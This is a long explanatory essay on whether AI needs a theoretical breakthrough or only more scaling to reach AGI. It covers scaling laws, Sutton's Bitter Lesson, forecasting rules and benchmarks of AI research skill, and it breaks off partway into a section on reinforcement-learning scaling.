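# Whether AI progress needs a theoretical advance, and how to weigh what researchers predict

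## The dispute between scaling and breakthroughs

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what it will take to build machines that match people at intellectual work. The scaling view holds that scaling existing methods, by using more computing power, more data and larger models, is enough to reach a stated milestone with ordinary engineering improvements. The breakthrough view holds that reaching the milestone requires a theoretical advance, meaning a new principle, method or understanding that goes beyond refining existing ones. If the scaling view is right, the companies now spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres are buying the main thing they need, and governments may have only a few years to prepare. If a theoretical advance is needed, the date depends on when someone makes it, which nobody can schedule.

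### Training and scaling a neural network

Nearly all the systems in dispute are neural networks. A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers, and each connection between two units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the other. The weights start out random. At each step of training, the computer passes an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and slightly adjusts each weight in the direction that would have reduced the error. Engineers call this gradient descent. After many steps, the weights hold patterns that nobody wrote down. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 independent experts, the first layers of an image network may come to detect edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects.

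A large language model (LLM), the kind of network behind ChatGPT, learns mostly from text, by predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Before training, a network given "the capital of France is" spreads its probabilities roughly evenly over its whole vocabulary. Each time the training text continues with "Paris", an adjustment to the network makes that word a little more probable.

Four terms describe what goes into such a model. Its parameters are mostly its weights, and large models have hundreds of billions of them. Its data are the examples it learns from. Compute is the amount of calculation needed to train or run it, measured in arithmetic operations. By the end of 2025 the largest training runs had probably passed 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The architecture specifies which units connect to which and what each layer does with its input. Most leading models use the transformer,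 an architecture from 2017 whose "attention" mechanism lets the network draw most on the words in a passage that are relevant to the word it is processing.

Scaling a model means increasing its parameters, data and compute together while keeping the architecture and training procedure broadly the same. Developers do this with some confidence because of scaling laws, which are measured regularities that link a model's prediction error to its size, data and compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, and the size of the datasets about 2.5-fold a year. Five years of fivefold growth would increase compute roughly 3,000-fold.

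Better methods have also cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of two to six a year, a trend called algorithmic progress. Proponents of scaling count these gains as ordinary engineering, so their view has always allowed that ideas have some value.

Reasoning models don't clearly support either side. Developers first train an LLM on a large amount of text (pre-training) and then refine it (post-training). To produce a reasoning model, they reward answers that a computer can check, and the model learns by trial and error to work through a problem at length before answering. Through 2025, capability gains came increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, and less from model size alone. Advocates of scaling can point to the compute that reasoning models use, while advocates of new ideas can point to the change in method.

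### Sutton's argument from earlier fields

The best-known case for relying on compute is a short essay by Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial, error and reward. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", because the price of computation keeps falling. Over the few years of a research project, the available compute looks fixed, so the quickest way to a better result is to build in what people know about the problem. But if the price of computation halves every two years, to take an illustrative figure, the same budget buys 32 times as much after ten. A method that can use the extra compute then overtakes one that relies on the researcher's knowledge.

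Sutton's evidence comes from four fields. In chess, the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search through possible moves. Most computer-chess researchers had tried to encode human understanding of the game, and they objected that "brute force" was not a general strategy or how people played. Go followed the same course 20 years later, with learning by self-play added to search. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the US military's research agency, systems that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did far more computation. Deep learning, which trains networks of many layers, later went further in the same direction. In computer vision, deep networks replaced hand-designed features such as edges. Sutton concludes that building in human knowledge helps at first and satisfies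 the researcher, but progress plateaus in the long run, and the breakthrough comes from an opposing approach that scales computation through search and learning.

Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" generalizes from four fields he chose and does not look for fields in which built-in knowledge kept its lead. Its argument also differs from the scaling view, because in all four fields a new method displaced an old one, and compute determined which method won. A reader who concludes from the essay that today's LLMs will reach a given milestone must also assume that LLMs are the method that will win this time.

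Sutton doubts that LLMs bear out his essay "The Bitter Lesson". In the interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that LLMs use massive computation but also build in a great deal of human knowledge, since people wrote the text. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to supersede LLMs. As a compromise, Patel proposed starting with an LLM and adding learning from experience. Sutton replied that researchers could always have started from human knowledge and then scaled, and that in practice this had always turned out badly, perhaps because people get locked into their first approach. He also called the bitter lesson an observation about one 70-year period, which need not hold for the next 70 years.

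### The abilities that scaling may not supply

People who think a breakthrough is needed usually name an ability that humans have and LLMs lack. They argue that the milestone requires this ability and that scaling will not produce it. The argument fails if either premise is false.

One such ability is learning from little experience. The news site Transformer, in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, compares a teenager in Florida, who may take the driving test after 50 supervised hours, with Waymo's self-driving system, which has covered more than 200 million miles on roads and billions more in simulation. At 40 miles an hour, 50 hours make 2,000 miles, so Waymo's system has had about 100,000 times as much practice on real roads alone. The comparison overstates how little experience the teenager needs, because it leaves out years of seeing, moving and riding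 as a passenger, and whatever evolution built in. The gap is still large, but the same article finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon.

A second candidate is a world model, an internal representation of how things behave that lets a system predict the results of an action. Sutton objects that LLMs predict what a person would say, not what will happen. Patel disagreed, arguing that a network could hardly imitate trillions of words without modelling the world they describe. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, has long worked on an alternative that predicts an abstract summary of what comes next rather than each word or pixel. A robot running one version, Meta's V-JEPA 2, moved unfamiliar objects on command. Both the large companies and their critics are pursuing world models. In early 2025, for example, Google DeepMind announced plans for models that simulate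 the world.

The third is continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring knowledge without losing what came before. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* (2026) explains why neural networks lack it. Knowledge is spread across all the weights, so training on something new overwrites what the same weights held, a sudden loss that researchers call "catastrophic forgetting". Developers therefore fix the weights before release, and a user who corrects a chatbot does not improve it for later conversations. The brain seems to avoid the problem by storing new memories quickly in the hippocampus, in patterns that overlap little, while the neocortex changes slowly. Patel considers the lack of continual learning a major bottleneck, but researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, have said that it may be easier to achieve than it looks. An LLM can already notice within a conversation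 that an approach has failed and try another, though Sutton replies that this makes no lasting change to the network.

### Definitions of the milestone

Whether these abilities are necessary depends on the milestone. The usual one is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that does most intellectual work at least as well as people, but definitions vary. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US research organisation RAND, lists eight. Language models drafted most of its text under the direction of four researchers, who checked it. The definition in OpenAI's charter refers to "most economically valuable work". Surveys of experts often ask about high-level machine intelligence, which can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. A stricter definition requires a system to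 match the best professionals at virtually every cognitive task. Another borrows from psychological testing and scores ten domains of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27 percent and its GPT-5 scored 57 percent, with long-term memory among the weak points. The other four definitions are based on whether a system can pursue goals independently, automate AI research, conduct scientific research from hypothesis to experiment, or bring about economic change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

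Something like continual learning is part of the goal if the definition includes a separate score for memory, but a system could do without it if the definition covers only finished work.

Two remarks in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026) show how much the meaning of "AGI" can vary. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, judged AGI to be 70 to 80 percent complete and expected it within a couple of years. Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, said it had already arrived, under a definition that an AI agent could meet by creating a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. But he put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

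Sarma and colleagues also separate three events that forecasters treat as one: a capable system first exists, organisations use it widely, and the economy or society measurably changes. Someone who predicts AGI by 2030 and someone who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right.

### Positions between the poles

The same report sorts expert opinion into three groups, one of which spans a wide range.

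| Group in Sarma and colleagues | What its members expect | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalists | Current architectures suffice, with incremental improvements | AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s |
| Paradigm shift advocates, nearer end | Scaling continues, but AGI also needs targeted innovations in architecture | AGI from the mid-2030s to the 2040s |
| Paradigm shift advocates, far end | Deep learning meets fundamental limits and a new paradigm must replace or extend it | AGI in the 2050s or later |
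| Economic skeptics | AI may advance quickly, but the economy absorbs it slowly | Economic transformation in the 2040s or later |

Sarma and colleagues call these ideal types and note that many experts hold hybrid views. The positions in adjacent rows can be similar. A maximalist allows for "incremental" improvements in method, and a moderate advocate of a paradigm shift asks for "targeted" ones. Two people with the same expectations about the next five years could therefore fall into different groups because they use the word "innovation" differently.

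Heads of leading laboratories often take this middle position. The blog post *AGI, ASI, A\*I* quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as saying that the company divides its effort equally between scaling and innovation, and that he is betting AGI will need both. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in 2026 that there was probably another architecture to find, one that would improve on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on its predecessors. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, took the remark as a surrender by the scaling side. But Altman said only that a much better architecture probably exists. One can believe this and still believe that the present architecture would reach AGI more slowly or at greater cost, whereas the breakthrough view holds that it would not reach AGI at all.

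The economic skeptics doubt that AI will change the economy quickly, because of regulation, robotics, company reorganisation and public opposition. They can accept either the scaling view or the breakthrough view of the technology itself, so their forecasts of slow growth are not evidence that AI research needs a new theory.

### Testimony, commitment and the order of judgement

A reader who cannot settle the technical question may turn to the predictions of people who work on it. People normally judge predictions by the predictor's track record. Anyone can score a weather forecaster who has given a 70 percent chance of rain on several hundred days by checking how often it rained. No one has such a score for AGI, because it has not arrived by any definition that both sides accept. Sarma and colleagues warn that skill at short, well-specified questions may not carry over to AGI, and they find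 no empirical basis for deciding whether AI researchers or practised forecasters deserve more weight.

The more direct evidence is also incomplete. Sarma and colleagues would look for it by testing whether models from training runs that cost $10 billion or more can handle tasks unlike any in their training. Companies also keep much of what they know about their methods private, so a researcher inside one may hold a view for good reasons that outsiders cannot inspect.

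Researchers may also have a stake in the dispute through their field, method, employer, investments or public position. Sutton, who wrote in 2019 of "psychological commitments" to one approach or the other, expects systems based on reinforcement learning, Sutton's own field, to supersede LLMs. Altman heads a company that sells LLMs, LeCun has founded one to build an alternative, and Marcus has argued against scaling in public for years. Any of them may be right, but a listener can't easily tell, because each would probably have said much the same thing if wrong.

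A forecast of this kind is easiest to judge in the following order.

1. Pin down the claim. Name the milestone and the date, and settle what would count as a theoretical advance.
2. Compare it with the record: how much past progress came from compute and how much from new ideas, and what became of earlier announcements that AI needed a new idea or that existing methods were enough.
3. List the forecaster's commitments and ask in which direction each would push.
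4. See what researchers say in surveys, to learn whether the forecaster speaks for many colleagues or few.
5. Estimate the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the forecast is if the claim is true than if it is false. Someone who would make the same forecast either way has a ratio of one, and that forecast should leave the reader's opinion where it was.

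## What "needs a theoretical advance" can mean, and whether it implies a long wait

Nobody can check the claim that AI needs a theoretical advance until the person making it defines "theoretical advance" and "needs." "Theoretical advance" can refer to a mathematical account of why learning works, a new architecture, a new training method, or a way of getting the same result from less compute. "Needs" can mean that AI cannot reach a given milestone without the advance, or only that reaching it will take longer or cost more. Even with both terms defined, the claim does not imply a date, although many people who hear that AI needs a breakthrough conclude that the milestone is decades away.

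### Mathematical understanding and the charge of alchemy

A theory of machine learning, in the strictest sense, would explain why training works and predict what a trained network will be able to do. Researchers do not have such a theory. Scaling laws are fitted to measurements, and nobody can calculate from first principles which tasks a model of a given size will master.

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, then a researcher at Google, made this gap the subject of a prize talk at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. "Machine learning has become alchemy," he said (Synced, 2017). Within days he and Benjamin Recht, with whom he had prepared the talk, explained in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017) that by alchemy they meant a way of working that produces practical results without explaining them. Much of their talk concerned gradient descent. Engineers adjust the design of a network until gradient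 descent can train it, so the networks in use are the ones that happen to suit that procedure. As a result, a procedure that reduces the training error faster can do worse on new examples. Rahimi and Recht also admired batch normalisation, which rescales the signals passing between layers, but admitted that they did not understand it.

They mainly proposed better experiments, of the controlled kind that physicists run, and only secondarily more theorems. "We're asking for more effort in justification, not less invention," they wrote.

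In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun called the comparison with alchemy insulting and, more importantly, wrong. LeCun argued that engineers have almost always built things before theorists explained them. For example, the telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, and the aeroplane before the theory of flight. In LeCun's view, theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up complicated ones only once they matter in practice. LeCun also thought Rahimi's attitude was dangerous because, by LeCun's account, the same attitude had led researchers to abandon neural networks for more than ten years. The networks already worked well, but nothing guaranteed that training would find a good solution, so researchers turned to methods they could prove things about.

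LeCun chose examples in which practice came before theory, but one of them, radio, also shows the reverse. Engineers built radios before anyone had a theory of information, but James Clerk Maxwell's equations had predicted radio waves about twenty years before Heinrich Hertz produced any. In machine learning, practice has mostly come first. Neither side in 2017 claimed that systems would stop improving until the mathematics caught up, and in the nine years since then LLMs have improved enormously while explanations of them have lagged. That record counts against the claim that AI cannot advance without mathematical understanding.

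LeCun nevertheless holds the breakthrough view. Sarma and colleagues report that he considers LLMs incapable of human-level intelligence because they lack world models, sensory contact with the world, and the ability to plan. The two positions are consistent because LeCun thinks AI needs a different kind of system, and engineers could find one by trial and error long before anyone understood it.

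### Architecture, training method and efficiency

A new architecture changes how the parts of a network connect and how information moves between them. People who bet on one have to define the old architecture. *Will the first AGI be a transformer?*, a question on the play-money betting site Manifold, counts a model as a transformer if attention layers do most of the mixing of information between tokens, the words and word fragments that the model processes. Variants of attention that need less compute still count. A model that relies mainly on recurrence, reading tokens in order and carrying a running summary forward, does not count.

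A new training method can change the examples or rewards a network learns from without changing its architecture, and that difference matters when betting on architectures. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?* tracks a wager between the researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush on whether a "Transformer-like" model will still lead on most language benchmarks on January 1, 2027. One trader there expected many new methods but still thought the transformer would keep its place, and dropped a bet against it after coming to expect that researchers would largely stop looking for architectures and work on reinforcement learning.

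The loosest sense of "advance" is an efficiency gain. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what may follow AGI, treats such gains as equivalent to extra hardware: a company whose methods become three times as efficient can do with its existing chips what previously took three times as many. The report attributes most of the gains to many small changes that add up, and few to breakthroughs on the scale of the transformer. If every such change is a theoretical advance, the breakthrough view is true but uninformative, because changes like these happen all the time.

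The three best-known changes of the past decade switch sides as the definition changes.

| Change | Mathematical understanding | New architecture | New training method | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Training on human feedback (2022) | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Reasoning models (2024) | No | No | Yes | Partly |

Before the transformer, the leading language networks were recurrent, so each step of the calculation had to wait for the previous one. A transformer processes all the tokens of a training passage at once, which suits chips that do thousands of sums in parallel. Engineers still train it by gradient descent, much as they trained its predecessors. The transformer was an architectural breakthrough, but it was also a way to get more performance from chips, and people who hold the scaling view expect engineers to keep finding improvements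 of that kind.

In training on human feedback, people first compare pairs of answers from an LLM. A second network learns to predict which answer people prefer, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the LLM towards answers the second network scores highly. This training turned a predictor of text into an assistant that follows instructions. Supporters of the scaling view can reply that the architecture stayed the same and that the training mostly drew out abilities the LLM had already learned in pre-training. The training is partly an efficiency gain, because a smaller model that follows instructions can be more useful than a larger one that doesn't.

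People who agree on the facts about reasoning models still disagree about how to classify them. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, lists chain of thought, the step-by-step working a model writes out before it answers, as a landmark discovery alongside the transformer. Sarma and colleagues place it among the supporting techniques that the scaling camp already allows for. Genewein and colleagues call it "test-time scaling", since a model that works for longer uses more compute on each question. All three descriptions are accurate. Reinforcement learning and step-by-step answers both existed beforehand, so whether combining them goes beyond refining existing methods is a matter of judgement. People can fairly cite reasoning models as evidence for either view only if they said in advance how they would classify such a change.

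### Impossible without it, or slower and dearer

A method that only saves compute can still decide whether a company reaches a milestone by a given date. Genewein and colleagues estimate that hardware performance per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year and spending on hardware about 2.5-fold, which together multiply the available compute by about 3.75 a year. Suppose a missing method would cut the compute needed for some milestone by a factor of 100. Without it, and with no other improvement in methods, companies would take about three and a half years to make up the difference, or more than eleven if spending stopped growing and only the hardware improved. Forecasters can therefore reasonably disagree about whether the method is necessary or merely convenient, depending on whether they expect spending to keep growing.

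The stronger claim is that no amount of compute would be enough. Supporting it requires an argument that some kind of system cannot do a particular thing at any size. For example, an LLM whose weights stay fixed after release cannot, by definition, store new knowledge in them, however large it is. This limit rules out a milestone only if reaching it requires learning that notes and records outside the network cannot replace.

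Mathematical results about attention can look like impossibility proofs when they are about how much computation it needs. *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, a blog post prompted by Altman's remark that a better architecture probably exists, cites lower bounds as evidence that the transformer's worst properties are built into its structure. One of these bounds concerns the computation needed for attention, which grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the length quadruples the computation. This makes long texts harder to process, but it doesn't make any task impossible. The proof of the bound also assumed the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation of a weaker form of the hypothesis, with a proof checked by the program Lean. Refuting the weaker form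 also refutes the strong one. As the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explained in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), results that assumed either form lose that support. The bound on attention is one of these results, but losing the bound doesn't by itself provide a faster way to compute attention.

### Whether "needed" means "far off"

Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, argued in May 2026 that a milestone could be close even if reaching it requires a theoretical advance. His argument starts from the size of the missing advance. LeCun expects AGI to come from deep learning but not from LLMs, which suggests an advance about as large as the transformer, then nine years old. Marcus wants to combine deep learning with something else, which suggests an advance closer in size to deep learning itself, whose modern form Alexander dates to 2010.

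Alexander uses Lindy's law to turn an age into a forecast. The law is a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. Suppose the present is equally likely to fall anywhere in the gap between one advance and the next, and let f be the fraction of the gap that has passed. If s years have passed, the whole gap lasts s/f years. The next advance arrives within t years if s/f ≤ s + t, which means f ≥ s/(s + t). Since f is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the chance of this is 1 − s/(s + t) = t/(s + t).

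With s = 9, the chance of a comparable advance is 3/12, or 25 percent, within three years and 9/18, or 50 percent, within nine. For an advance the size of deep learning, s is 16, and the chance reaches 25 percent after a little over five years. Alexander concludes that even people who think LLMs will never be AGI should put a 25 percent chance on the missing advance arriving within three to five years, which is about when supporters of the scaling view expect AGI.

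The conclusion holds against anyone who treats "needs a breakthrough" as a reason to ignore the next decade. But it compares a 25 percent chance on one side with the date the other side considers likely. The formula's even-odds dates are 2035 for a transformer-sized advance and 2042 for one the size of deep learning, close to the range that Sarma and colleagues report for moderate advocates of a paradigm shift. The formula also allows for long waits. With s = 9, it gives a 25 percent chance of waiting more than 27 years and a 10 percent chance of waiting more than 81.

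The choice of s largely determines the answer. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) gives a more general formula that can use several past events. If S events have occurred in the last T years, counting the one that opens the period, the chance of no further event in the next t years is (1 + t/T)<sup>−S</sup>. With a single event, this reduces to Alexander's rule. The two formulas give very different forecasts from 2026 when applied to the landmarks on Alexander's list.

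| Past advances that count as comparable | Chance of another within 3 years | Within 9 years |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought (2024) | 60% | 82% |
| Training on human feedback (2022) | 43% | 69% |
| Transformer (2017) | 25% | 50% |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16% | 36% |
| Multi-layer networks (1967) | 5% | 13% |
| All four since 2010 | 50% | 83% |
| All five since 1967 | 22% | 51% |

The rule's estimates also change sharply after a landmark. At the end of 2009, 42 years after the multi-layer network, it would have put the chance of another landmark within a year at about 2 percent, but modern deep learning arrived within the year. At the end of 2011, it would have given even odds of the next landmark by the end of 2012, but the transformer didn't arrive until 2017. These misses don't refute the rule, because unlikely things happen, but they show how little evidence it uses.

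Alexander considers the rule an upper bound on the wait. Later discoveries may be harder than earlier ones, but the number of AI researchers has grown very fast, and AI systems are beginning to add to their work. The gaps between landmarks in the list have shrunk from 43 years to seven, five and two, which seems to support his view. But such lists tend to include more landmarks from recent years, because people have forgotten the smaller advances of earlier decades. Sevilla and Erdil warn that the rule underestimates the wait when the record is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait.

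Whether there is such a reason depends on the comparison class. Alexander's estimate covers any advance as large as the transformer, while people who hold the breakthrough view usually think AI lacks a particular ability, such as continual learning, which a large advance might not supply. If only one in three large advances would supply it, s is effectively 27, and the chance within three years falls from 25 to 10 percent. If the milestone needs any two advances of that size, the chance of both within three years is 25 percent of 25 percent, or about 6 percent.

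A sceptic can also count from when researchers first took up the problem. If they have worked on the missing ability for 36 years without success, the same formula gives 3/39, about 8 percent, for the next three years. Even this may be too high. According to *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, rules of this kind typically overestimate the chance of events that have never happened, and a forecaster does better to start from how often similar events have occurred.

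The remaining objection is that a new method takes time to put into use. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT. Alexander replies that companies spent most of that time building up compute, which they now have, so a laboratory that believed in a new method could quickly train a very large model with it. He may be underestimating the delay. Rahimi and Recht's complaint about gradient descent implies that a new method competes against models that engineers have spent years fitting to the existing procedure, so it may look worse than it is until they fit models to it too. LeCun's account of the abandoned neural networks suggests that researchers can pass over a good method for a decade. With a lag of two years, a system ready for use within three years needs an invention within one, and the chance drops from 25 to 10 percent.

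Alexander has another argument that does not depend on the formula. While LLMs keep improving with scale, companies have little reason to risk their compute on anything else, so the absence of a successor today is weak evidence that none exists. If the improvement stopped, he expects that companies would try the alternatives they already have, and that progress would resume where it had left off after some months of confusion. This prediction assumes that one of those untested alternatives works, which supporters of the breakthrough view deny.

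### Whether AI can supply the advance

Estimates based on past waits assume that people will make the discoveries, at roughly the same rate as before. That assumption would be wrong if AI systems could find the missing advance. Sarma and colleagues report a strong form of the breakthrough view, which holds that current systems may be unable to invent the architectures that would replace them, because that takes creative leaps they cannot reliably make. If so, progress would still have to wait for human insight, however much research was automated.

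In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested part of this ability by giving AI models eight open problems of the kind AI companies work on, such as selecting training data or pre-training a small language model. Each model chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same in every run, carried out the experiments. Each run could use 40 hours of computing on a single H100, a chip common in AI research. At least two of 24 human experts attempted each problem under the same limits, and the best human attempt set the standard. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest of the 20 models, was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as that standard (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). This measure of efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of the final results has improved more steadily, doubling about every 15 months.

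To see whether the models produced new ideas, Jaffe and Sherburn had another AI model search the literature and sort 540 of their submissions into four classes. A "tuned" submission adjusted an existing recipe, a "composed" one put published parts together, a "modified" one changed the structure of a part, and an "invented" one contained a part not found in the literature. None of the 540 was invented, nor were any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs. Combinations and modifications became more common as the runs became more efficient.

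That does little to support the view that Sarma and colleagues report, because the human experts invented nothing either. Of their submissions, 20 percent were tuned, 72 percent composed and 8 percent modified. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to develop a new idea, and the test cannot separate people from models on this point. The bar for invention is also high. The transformer might have counted only as modified, because translation systems had used attention for several years before 2017.

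"TasteVal" doesn't test how well models choose research problems, which may be the part of research that matters most for finding a new paradigm. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) comes closer by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals is better and comparing their answers with the judgement of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and an estimated 77 percent for agreement among the researchers themselves. The benchmark has only 92 pairs, and because it scores agreement with the researchers, a model with better judgement than theirs would lose marks for disagreeing.

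Jaffe and Sherburn also found weaknesses. On four of the problems, they withheld the scoring rule so that the model had to devise its own measure of progress. Efficiency roughly halved for both models they tried, although with so few problems the drop could be chance. In the best human runs, people measured how much results varied between runs and ignored gains smaller than that variation, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

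Mathematics gives stronger evidence that AI systems can have new ideas. Genewein and colleagues point to AI-generated work on the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, the Exponential Time Hypothesis and the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum speed-ups. According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026), Lean has checked the refutation of the hypothesis and the proof of the conjecture, and human experts have also gone through the proof of the conjecture. These results make it hard to maintain that current systems cannot make conceptual leaps at all. It is still unclear whether this ability carries over to designing learning systems, because a computer can check a proof with little computation, whereas an idea for a new architecture may need a large and expensive training run before anyone knows whether it works.

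The answer again depends on the sense of "theoretical advance". AI systems already find efficiency gains, and "TasteVal" measures how well they do it, but no one has yet shown comparable evidence that they can find a successor to the transformer. Forecasts depend on how far the skill extends. Jaffe and Sherburn put their growth rate into an existing model of AI progress and found that its median date for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. This assumes that the skills they did not measure, including choosing problems, improve just as fast.

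### Writing a claim that someone can check

A usable claim needs a milestone, a date and a definition of "new". The two views should disagree about the milestone. Sarma and colleagues note that both sides expect scores on standard benchmarks to keep rising, so a higher score wouldn't show which side is right. The definition must make clear in advance whether hybrids, new training methods and extra compute at the time of use count as new, or the parties will argue about the next change as they argue about reasoning models. The wager between Frankle and Rush has a date and a measure, but its weak point is the word "Transformer-like". Forecasters on Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024) have put the chance that transformers will still lead in January 2027 at 98 percent.

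A general form is: "By [date], no system built only from [what counts as existing methods] will reach [milestone], even with [compute budget]." Filled in, it might read as follows.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Date | December 31, 2031 |
| Existing methods | Attention does most of the mixing between tokens, and the weights stay fixed after release. Any training method counts as existing, and so do written notes that the system keeps for itself. |
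| Milestone | The system does a newly hired accountant's computer work for twelve months, with no more correction than the employer gives a human recruit. |
| Compute budget | Whatever the largest developers can afford by that date |

A supporter of the breakthrough view who accepts this wording loses if such a system succeeds by the end of 2031, and otherwise the supporter of the scaling view loses. Someone who thinks the missing advance would only save money has to make a different claim, such as that systems whose weights keep changing after release will reach the same milestone at least two years sooner, or with a tenth of the compute.

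## How much past progress came from computing power and how much from new ideas

Supporters of the scaling view cite the past decade's growth in training compute, and supporters of the breakthrough view cite the transformer. Researchers have tried to measure both contributions. Scaling laws describe how performance improves with more compute when the method stays the same, and estimates of algorithmic progress measure how much less compute a better method needs for the same performance. Working out how much of the total progress came from each is harder than measuring either one.

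### What ten times the compute buys in pre-training

Engineers judge a language model during pre-training by its loss. To calculate it, they take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next, then average the results. A loss of 2 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of e<sup>−2</sup>, or 13.5 percent. The loss can't reach zero, because nobody can predict ordinary text perfectly.

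In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. The loss followed a power law in whichever resource was in short supply.

| Ingredient in short supply | Formula | Effect of ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | L = (8.8 × 10<sup>13</sup> / N)<sup>0.076</sup> | Loss falls 16% |
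| Training tokens, D | L = (5.4 × 10<sup>13</sup> / D)<sup>0.095</sup> | Loss falls 20% |
| Compute, C, in units of 8.64 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations | L = (3.1 × 10<sup>8</sup> / C)<sup>0.050</sup> | Loss falls 11% |

Because the exponents are small, halving the loss would take 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, times the compute. But the trends held over more than six orders of magnitude, so a developer could forecast the loss of a large model from the results of small ones. Kaplan and colleagues advised spending most of any extra compute on making the model larger. With ten times the compute, a developer would train a model about 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text.

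Developers took the advice, and built models with hundreds of billions of parameters while leaving the text at around 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, then showed that the advice was wrong. At DeepMind they trained more than 400 models and found that size and data should grow in equal proportion. They traced the earlier error partly to the small size of Kaplan's models and partly to a training schedule that Kaplan's team had kept the same length for every run. Their formula has three parts:

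L = E + A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup>

E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which no amount of scaling removes. The other two terms are the errors from a finite model and finite text. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and two colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI rebuilt 240 of the data points from a published plot and found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. They obtained E = 1.817, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366. Their constants imply an optimal ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter, which is the ratio DeepMind had used, while the original constants imply about 70.

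The corrected formula shows the effect of compute at the scale of DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla models. Training a model takes about 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so the two took nearly the same amount of compute.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Error from size | Error from data | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
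| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| Ten times Chinchilla's compute | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.055 | 0.049 | 1.921 |
| A hundred times | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.886 |

Ten times the compute lowers Chinchilla's loss by less than 3 percent, which raises the typical probability of the right token from 13.9 to 14.6 percent. Scaling can't reduce the loss below a floor of 1.817, but the part above that floor shrinks by a third. Kaplan's formula gives an 11 percent reduction in loss for the same increase in compute because it has no floor, so the whole loss counts as removable.

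Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. By the corrected formula, a model with Chinchilla's proportions could have matched Gopher's loss with about half of Gopher's compute. DeepMind got this saving by finding better proportions for existing components, without inventing a new one.

According to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), it remains unclear why the loss in these curves falls as a power law. A given drop in loss also doesn't correspond to a known gain in ability.

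### Reinforcement learning

Reasoning models gave developers a new place to spend compute. In reinforcement learning, engineers usually measure success as the share of test problems that the model solves. That share can't pass 100 percent, so the curve must flatten. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Khatri and colleagues fitted this formula:

R(C) = R<sub>0</sub> + (A − R<sub>0</sub>) / (1 + (C<sub>mid</sub>/C)<sup>B</sup>)

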